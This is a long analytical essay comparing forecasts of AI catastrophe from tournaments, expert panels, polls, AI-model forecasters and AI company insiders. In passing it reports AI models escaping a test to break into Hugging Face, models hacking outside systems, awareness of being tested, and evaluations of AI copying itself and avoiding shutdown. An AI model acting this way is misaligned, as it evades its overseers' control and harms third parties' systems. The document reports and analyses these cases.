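The participants and researchers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would reduce the disagreement between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

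That figure is small partly because a consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% therefore can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to news that would raise it to 1%. Karger recalled that the sceptics gave the finding about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. If it did not happen, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%. So they had to expect little change, even though the finding would multiply their estimate by ten. The concerned participants would worry less if evaluators had found no such abilities by 2030.

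The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The sceptics cared about new lethal technologies and cases of AI systems seeking power harmfully, while the concerned participants cared about progress in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Faster progress on many AI abilities, or larger economic effects, would not have changed either group's views much. A more revealing crux was whether others on a participant's own side would change their minds. This could simply mean that participants trust well-informed colleagues, but it could also mean that they hold these views partly as members of a group.

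Rosenberg and colleagues asked about one crux at a time. Several surprises together might change people's minds more than these results suggest, and people may also be bad at predicting how they would react.

### Near agreement over 1,000 years

The groups came much closer when the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in human well-being. The median concerned participant gave such an outcome a 40% chance and the median sceptic gave it 30%. They also agreed that AI would probably outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%.

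Much of their disagreement was therefore about timing. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. But timing cannot be the only difference. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over 1,000 years, about 2.7% would fall before 2100, more than 20 times their estimate for an existential catastrophe by then. They must have expected most of the danger to come later, or to be less severe than extinction or permanent collapse.

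Changing only the severity narrowed the gap less. The two groups' median estimates of the probability that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 were 32% and 1%. These differ by a factor of 32, compared with about 170 for an existential catastrophe.

Agreement about the next millennium may also be less impressive than it looks, since 30% and 40% are natural answers for people who have little idea. Still, the sceptics did not find their own short-term estimates reassuring, and one remarked that "a 1% risk is a high risk".

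Rosenberg and colleagues traced the remaining disagreement to broader views of the world. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which wiped out large mammals on most continents. Both groups took an outside view but used different reference classes, as analysts did with house prices before 2008.

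### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them. Superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The educated public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

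AI was an exception to the general parity. The table shows the probability each group had given to what actually happened.

| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
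| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Their median date for the Olympiad result was 2035, and the experts' was 2030. The four results are far from independent, because the same advances in language models drove all of them. They would favour the experts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but favour them by only perhaps 2 or 4 to 1 when counted as a single surprise.

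The experts' greater accuracy on AI could reflect useful inside knowledge. It could also mean that they expected faster technological change in general, which would have helped them on AI, where progress was fast. The results for two climate technologies, where progress was slow, support that reading. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

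Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and these rules do well on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not beat extending the trend.

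The organisers found that the third of participants who were most worried about AI and the third who were least worried made very similar short-run forecasts. This helps explain why accuracy did not correlate with long-run beliefs, since the two groups would score about the same on those questions whichever was right about the long run.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1. Even a yes would mainly test beliefs about how fast AI develops. The 2023 participants agreed that powerful AI was likely this century but disagreed about whether it would destroy humanity.

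## Panels and surveys on AI catastrophe since 2025

The experts in the 2022 tournament were a convenience sample, so their high estimates may have depended on who happened to take part. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a broader panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions about AI every month. Its experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

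The institute chose the experts for their standing in their fields. More than half of the computer scientists are professors, and 20 of the industry members work for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The policy members come from organisations as different as RAND, Brookings and AI Now. LEAP's "experts" therefore include operators, risk specialists and scholars from adjacent fields. The public sample is not entirely typical of the public, because many of its members had been especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the American population.

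### What LEAP's experts expect

The ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe, defined as in the 2022 tournament as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' median was 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. For a catastrophe of that size from any cause, the medians were 4.2% and 10%.

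The experts also answered for two scenarios described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If progress is slow, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. If it is rapid, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
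| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the estimated risk by about twelve for 2030 and by five for the two later dates. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the increase to policy and society having less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the damage would ever reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

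Even if AI equals the best humans by 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at 10%. Disagreement about the speed of progress alone therefore can't explain estimates like Irving's 50%. Someone who gives that number must also think powerful AI is much more dangerous than most of this panel does.

### Has the gap with superforecasters shrunk?

The gap between experts and superforecasters has probably narrowed, mainly because LEAP's experts are less worried than the experts surveyed in 2022. In 2022, AI experts gave a 12% probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, 5.6 times the superforecasters' 2.13%. If superforecasters still gave 2.13%, the LEAP experts' estimate would be 2.3 times theirs. For a catastrophe from any cause, the LEAP experts gave 10%, which is half of what the 2022 experts gave and almost the same as the 2022 superforecasters' 9%.

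The institute's summary of the ninth survey gives only the experts' answers to the catastrophe questions, so the ratio of 2.3 rests on an old figure for superforecasters. Superforecasters have changed their minds on a related question, which level of impact AI is most likely to have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that they most often chose "technology of the decade" in LEAP's first survey, but "technology of the century" in the eighth, with 43% choosing it. Among experts who answered both surveys, the share choosing "century" rose from 38% to 53%. If superforecasters also raised their estimates of catastrophe, the gap is even smaller than the ratio suggests.

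AI advanced a great deal between 2022 and 2026, which would be expected to make the same kind of expert more worried. The drop from 12% to 5% therefore suggests that the choice of experts matters, consistent with a selection effect. Another possible explanation is that the two panels disagree more about when powerful AI will arrive than about how dangerous it would be. The tournament's AI experts had expected unusually fast progress, and LEAP's experts gave 10%, close to the 12% from 2022, when they assumed rapid progress.

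Profession does not seem to be the main source of disagreement. In LEAP's first three surveys, the institute compared forecasts of AI progress by computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. The questions were about AI progress, so the professions could still disagree about catastrophe.

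Superforecasters were more worried than experts about a smaller disaster, defined as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often imagined cyberattacks or AI errors in critical infrastructure.

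Superforecasters, then, are not generally complacent about AI. The groups disagree about how far the harm could spread. An AI catastrophe would also count as one of these smaller events, so the experts' medians imply that if a major AI disaster happens by 2050, there is only about a one in 31 chance of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity.

Experts and superforecasters also both gave a 50% chance that American, British or EU authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count towards the forecast because Anthropic had already released both models, so a forecaster who foresaw this kind of government intervention would get no credit for it.

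### Why the MIT panel gave 10% where LEAP gave 0.3%

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report much higher probabilities in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of the 24, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome by September 2030 was at least 10%. The highest average, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons, was 21.5%, about 70 times the LEAP experts' 0.3% for 2030.

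Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

Most of the difference comes from the meaning of "catastrophic". LEAP's catastrophe means more than 800 million deaths. In the MIT study, one million deaths was enough, as was a loss of $100 billion or damage on the scale of a civilisation to something intangible, such as democracy. LEAP's question about a smaller disaster is a better comparison because it has the same financial threshold. Assuming that such an event happens by 2050, LEAP's experts thought there was an even chance that it would come by 2035. They also gave a one in four chance for 2031. If that figure makes the same assumption, their overall probability for 2031 is

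62% × 25% = about 16%

which is in the same range as the MIT experts' answers.

| | LEAP, large catastrophe | LEAP, smaller disaster | MIT study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths needed | over 10% of humanity | 50 | over 1 million |
| Or financial loss | does not count | $100 billion | over $100 billion |
| Or intangible harm | does not count | does not count | civilisation-scale |
| Deadline | 2030 | 2031 | September 2030 |
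| Summary statistic | median | from medians | mean |
| Probability | 0.3% | about 16% | 12.8% to 21.5% for the five most severe risks |

A loss of $100 billion is also more likely than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. LEAP's experts expect $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028, even if AI progress is slow. If annual losses don't fall between those years or afterwards, the total for 2026–2030 would exceed $150 billion, although criminals would cause much of that without AI. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a pilot test because some risks already cost more than that each year.

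The MIT study also reports means, which a few very high answers can pull upwards. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean was three times the median. The answer format may also have mattered, because experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who divided the points evenly would have given catastrophe 20%, which is close to the highest averages in the study.

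The main scenario also assumed that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks. When experts assumed "pragmatic" measures instead, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. Forecasters answering LEAP's basic question must judge for themselves how much people will do to reduce the risks.

Recruitment pushed in the same direction because the entry criteria favoured risk specialists. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions participants from the British and Korean AI safety institutes, as well as professors, policymakers and bank risk managers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through other participants, and 163 took part. Most of the other 109 participants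 presumably came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks. Participants rated only the risks they knew well, and Saeri and colleagues accept that such people may be more worried than most experts.

The MIT panel still looks more pessimistic after these adjustments. LEAP's 16% covers any kind of AI disaster and requires only 50 deaths, whereas each MIT figure is for one risk out of 24. Treating the MIT risks as independent would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe from 18 risks at 10% each, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. Whatever the correlation, the chance of at least one cannot be lower than the highest single figure, 21.5%, or higher than 100%. The panel's overall estimate is therefore between 1.3 and about six times LEAP's, a much smaller gap than the original factor of 70. The comparison is still rough, because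 the MIT study also counts gradual harms such as rising inequality.

### Do people worry more once they know the arguments?

LEAP and the MIT study can't show why some AI researchers are worried and others are not. Field tested one possible reason, that many researchers have never encountered the arguments for concern. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. The respondents who knew least about AI safety concepts were the least concerned about catastrophe.

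One of the concepts was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. It is central to the case for worrying, yet 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. (Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, which can't be right if the other 37% knew at least a little about it.) Even so, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

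Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject, so their concern may come before their knowledge. The test also partly measures vocabulary, since someone can understand why a machine might resist being switched off without knowing what safety researchers call it. The 2023 follow-up to the tournament gives more direct evidence on whether explanation changes minds. Weeks of studying the arguments barely changed its sceptics' views, but most of them were superforecasters, and machine learning researchers might respond differently.

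Field's group averages, where 5 means strong agreement, suggest where the disagreement lies.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AI better than the best scientists | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |

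The groups nearly agree that AI would develop such drives, which is the idea behind instrumental convergence. They disagree much more about whether people could still turn the AI off and whether today's methods would lead to such AI at all. The sample included only about seven safety researchers, so this is weak evidence at best.

Larger surveys of AI researchers also have problems. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which produced the well-known median of 5%, may have been biased towards an alarmist view. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, note that concerns about AI mix technical and social questions, most of which a single probability of extinction leaves out.

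In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers who answered a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is evidence of widespread unease, but we can't infer from it what probability of catastrophe they would give. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% could reasonably want to slow down, and one who puts it at 10% could oppose a pause because rivals would catch up.

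### What Americans mean by "likely"

The public sounds much more worried in opinion polls than in LEAP. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 adults, most Americans said it was somewhat or very likely that AI will one day destroy humanity (Android Central, *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day*). In LEAP, the median member of the public gave only a 35% chance to an event that might kill 50 people.

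The missing deadline explains part of this. "One day" could be centuries away, while LEAP's question ends in 2050. The public members of LEAP also expect slower AI progress than the experts do, which would make a disaster by 2050 seem less likely to them. Some answers to the YouGov survey are hard to reconcile. The survey found that 61% of respondents thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, so more than one in ten must have called both this and catastrophe likely. An AI less intelligent than people could conceivably destroy them, but probably few respondents had this in mind.

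Small changes of wording produce very different results. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Pollsters interviewed the voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, while LEAP's ninth survey was running. The results are compatible, because half of LEAP's public sample gave a probability above 35%, and the 27% could all belong to that half.

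In September 2026, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) appears to describe the same poll, though its headline refers to fear rather than perceived risk. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73% concerned about a potential threat to human survival. None of these percentages measures how likely respondents think catastrophe is, since someone can be concerned about a 1% risk.

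In the Quinnipiac survey, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans do fear that AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it. Yet only 6% of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two most important issues.

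Having worked in technology apparently makes little difference. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* found that 41% of Americans, and 43% of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, were concerned that some technology would end the human race. Few of those workers would have built AI systems, though, and respondents could equally have been thinking of nuclear weapons.

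### When AI models make the forecast

Since September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute has also asked AI systems to forecast catastrophes. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web, chooses its sources and submits a probability with a short rationale. The process runs weekly, and the published figure is the median of four models' forecasts. At launch the models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.

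The models' forecasts were more pessimistic than those of LEAP's experts. Their median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the experts' median, and the 2100 figure is two and a half times the experts' median. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%. For the median to be 6%, the other two models must both have given between 4.5% and 7.5%.

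The main reason to trust the models' forecasts is their record. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. Models can also answer hundreds of questions, which would exhaust a human panel, so the institute can ask about many dates and levels of harm and repeat the exercise when the news changes. When each model assumed that AI capabilities in March 2027 would be at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42.

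ForecastBench, however, can only score questions that have resolved, and in the 2022 tournament accuracy on such questions barely correlated with beliefs about long-run risk. An AI model may match superforecasters at predicting next year's events without being better than anyone else at predicting events in 2100. The estimates from Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by a factor of five, nearly as large as the gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022.

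The models' forecasts aren't independent either. The models learned from text that people wrote, including decades of argument about AI risk, and they can look up experts' forecasts, so their 6% could partly repeat those views. All four models also come from two companies that sell AI, and training could unintentionally make a model more reassuring or more alarming about its maker's products. There is no clear evidence of either effect, but agreement among three such models deserves less weight than agreement among three people who reached their views separately.

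If no AI catastrophe happens by 2030, that will favour the experts' 0.3% over the models' 0.47% by only about 1.002 to 1. AIRO's forecasts for less severe harms are a better test. They cover epidemics that people cause, cyberattacks and incidents involving misaligned AI, with thresholds such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage.

### A forecast about epidemics that was out of date

The institute had already studied one of these risks with human forecasters. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, or 1.5% a year if AI language models could match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.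 Over ten years, those rates imply a 3% and a 14% chance of such an epidemic, respectively.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but when researchers ran the test, they found that OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already reached it. Taken literally, the experts' answers meant that the risk was five times as high as they thought. A participant could fairly reply that the test was probably a weaker sign of danger than it had seemed, since a model passed it so early. Experts also thought two safeguards, mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders and stronger protections on AI models, would together bring the risk back down to 0.4%.

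Superforecasters and specialists have mostly given similar answers about biological risk from AI, though they disagree about AI catastrophe in general. The path from a model's abilities to an epidemic is easier to describe step by step, so broad views about how fragile the world is may affect their answers less. But both groups were wrong about how soon AI would pass the test, so their agreement did not guarantee that they were right.

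## Warnings from inside AI companies

Reactor manufacturers, NASA's managers and mortgage bankers mostly gave reassuring estimates of the dangers in their own work. Many people who build AI instead publicly give probabilities of catastrophe well above the medians from panels of experts and forecasters, and most of them continue to build it.

The best-known warning came from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, so he built models rather than specializing in risk. In posts collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many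 executives tone this down for the press.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone at ">10% within the next decade", and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). His figure is at least five times the 2% that LEAP's experts gave for 2050, even though LEAP's question allows 14 more years and requires only a tenth of humanity to die.

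Other employees agreed without giving a number. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probability of literal extinction, but that humanity would be "quite lucky" to avoid all the bad outcomes at the current pace. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* describes how critics responded within days. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the reaction a "doom loop" while his department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic. The AI researcher Gary Marcus considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks, but knew of no realistic way for AI to kill all humans.

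### What Amodei's 25% referred to

Dario Amodei described his 25% more vaguely than the Forecasting Research Institute, which calls it a chance of human extinction. At a conference in September 2025, an interviewer asked for his "p(doom)", the usual shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well" (Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025)). He named no date, and "really, really badly" might well include a permanent dictatorship. The two figures also leave no room for a mediocre future, so they look more like a rough split than a careful estimate.

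Hubinger's estimate has also changed in retelling. It was 10% over ten years, but *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) gives the deadline as 2030. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's estimate would imply only about a 4% risk by the end of 2030.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, is at the other extreme. In *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Hong (2026) quotes him as giving a "0% chance" that the world ends by 2030, though he also called concerns about AI safety legitimate. In 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity as ridiculous.

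| Who | Connection to AI | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic, alignment science | over 10% | everyone dies | 2036 |
| Dario Amodei | runs Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Elon Musk | owns the developer of the Grok models | up to 20% | "doom" | none |
| Geoffrey Hinton | left Google in 2023 | about 10% | human extinction | none |
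| Buck Shlegeris | AI safety researcher | "maybe 20%" | misaligned AI ends normal life | November 2027 |
| Jensen Huang | runs Nvidia | 0% | end of the world | 2030 |

Shlegeris's estimate, quoted at length in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026), will be the first to resolve. It covers death and enslavement, but also collateral damage such as a major war set off by AI. If the year passes without any of these, that will favour a sceptic's near-zero estimate over his by only 1.25 to 1.

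### Why 1,134 signatures don't add up to a probability

Coxon and Hubinger had both signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July open letter that asked the American government to support tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option of a pause but did not ask for one, as The Decoder reported in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

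The copy of the list from 28 July that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier* has 1,134 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Of these, 533 work at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI and 191 at Google. This is good evidence that concern extends well beyond a few disgruntled researchers, but poor evidence of how likely the signatories think a catastrophe is, because people also take precautions against events they don't expect, such as insuring their houses against fire.

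The signatories' views differ widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" towards AI that improves itself. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet. Nate Kratzer of Meta expected a good outcome but thought the risk of catastrophe was high enough to take seriously. Danny Sawyer of Google warned that slowing down without proper care could do more harm than good, and signed because he preferred a planned slowdown to a panicked one. Some signatories were recruiters or sales staff, whose work gives them no special knowledge of the technology.

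The list also doesn't show how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign. Signing probably carried little risk for many employees, because OpenAI and Anthropic both soon endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Still, 267 people signed anonymously, so some apparently thought signing might hurt them.

### Do AI company staff know something outsiders don't?

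Staff work with models months before anyone else does. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) presents Coxon as one of several people who have seen AI's most advanced abilities up close. He told Axios that models' awareness of being tested, once science fiction, was now "just a daily fact" of the work. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into outside systems, including an internal research model that the public could not use (Veiga, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026).

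LEAP's ninth survey closed on 10 June, before these disclosures, so timing could explain some of the gap between Hubinger and the panel. It probably doesn't explain most of the gap, because the AI models in the Forecasting Research Institute's September forecast could read about the incidents online, and their median probability of a catastrophe by 2030 was still only 0.47%.

Coxon's explanations don't depend much on secrets either. When CNN asked how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to a public incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said his main fear was AI that makes itself more intelligent, not what current models can do. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. So he was mostly warning about models that nobody has seen yet, where he has less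 of an advantage over a well-informed outsider.

The Anthropic researcher Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. If he is right, this is the reverse of the pattern at NASA, where managers were far more relaxed than engineers. Senior staff may be more concerned because they know more about what is coming. But Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that emphasised safety, so its most senior people may have been worried from the start.

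### Worried people who join anyway

Many people who worry about AI believe that someone will build it regardless, and that careful people should therefore be among the builders. This gives them a reason to work on a technology they fear, whereas someone who thinks nuclear reactors are too dangerous has little reason to build one. Coxon took roughly this path. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to a *PBS NewsHour* interview carried by TPT, and concluded within months that no company could develop AI safely under competitive pressure.

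The July letter fits this account, since Google is much larger than Anthropic but had about a third as many signatories. Field's survey also suggests that such concern is not typical of the wider industry. The reversal may therefore be limited to a few companies that attract worried people, and to the employees who choose to speak.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) counted at least 10 people who had left the biggest AI companies by June 2025 over grave concerns. Each departure makes the remaining staff slightly less worried on average, unless someone equally worried takes the job.

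### Are the warnings advertising?

Warning that AI could end civilisation might help companies sell it, because the warning implies that the technology is very powerful. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, reports that sceptics see the companies' warnings as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful. The timing of Hubinger's post added to the suspicion. Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion, and many people took the post for either a blunder or calculated "fear marketing" (Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026)).

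Competitors and suppliers have made the accusation too. A leaked memo attributed to Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, described Anthropic's narrative as "built on fear" and on the idea that a small elite should control AI, according to Business Today (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang suggested that the people issuing warnings want relief from existing laws. Both accusers have interests of their own, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic and a slowdown in AI development could reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

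Amodei called an earlier claim about his motives "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard" (Fortune, 2025). He said he had good reason to want progress, because his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within four years.

A better reply is that the warnings also provoke political opposition. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, responded to Coxon by demanding that Anthropic's listing be paused for an investigation. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. A company trying to sell shares would be unlikely to want its head of alignment science to announce that it has no plan for controlling its future products.

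The banks had mortgage securities to sell, so their commercial incentive to give low estimates of risk was clearer. A warning about AI may attract both investors and regulators, so it isn't obvious whether an AI company gains more from high estimates or low ones.

### What speaking out cost

Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. His resignation is a stronger sign of sincerity than Anthropic employee Drake Thomas's statement that he would give up his equity for a 1% higher chance of survival, because Thomas has no way to make that trade. But Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, and his posts reached more than 100 million people, which some would consider a reward.

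In an earlier open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies (The Hill). If such agreements kept people quiet, the public warnings of those years may have understated the concern inside the companies.

A personal sacrifice is evidence that people believe what they say, but not that they are right. The securitisation managers who bought bigger houses in 2005 also risked their own money on their beliefs, and they lost it.

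### Ball's and Harford's objections

The science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but still thinks the public should discount what they say. According to the subheading of *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), working in the industry makes people "less reliable commentators, not more". Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number, which seemed "plucked out of thin air". He also thinks insiders exaggerate the benefits of AI, and cites the forecast by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

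Ball also quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blames the Hugging Face incident on poor security, because OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Her explanation weakens the incident as evidence that people can't control AI, but it is not very reassuring, since part of Hubinger's fear is that companies will be careless with much more capable systems.

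The economist Tim Harford doubts that anyone could produce a sensible estimate. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) notes that the usual way to hold forecasters to account is to set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work for human extinction. Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Harford also questions what such a number is for. He recalls a computer maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously considered whether mainframes or laptops would supply it. Similarly, even if the 10% estimate were correct, a government could not learn from it which failure to prevent.

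These are good reasons not to treat Hubinger's figure as a measurement, but they apply equally to Huang's zero, which has no better method behind it. Even a rough number, unlike the phrase "could kill us all", shows that Hubinger and LEAP's experts really disagree and aren't just describing the same small risk in different words.

### Company leaders' record on AI progress

Ball's subheading also claims that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) checked some of them against 18 months of progress and found that most forecasters had expected too little. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because what they predicted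 within six months usually took between six and 18 months.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, more optimistic than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
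| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers in late 2024) | September 2026 |

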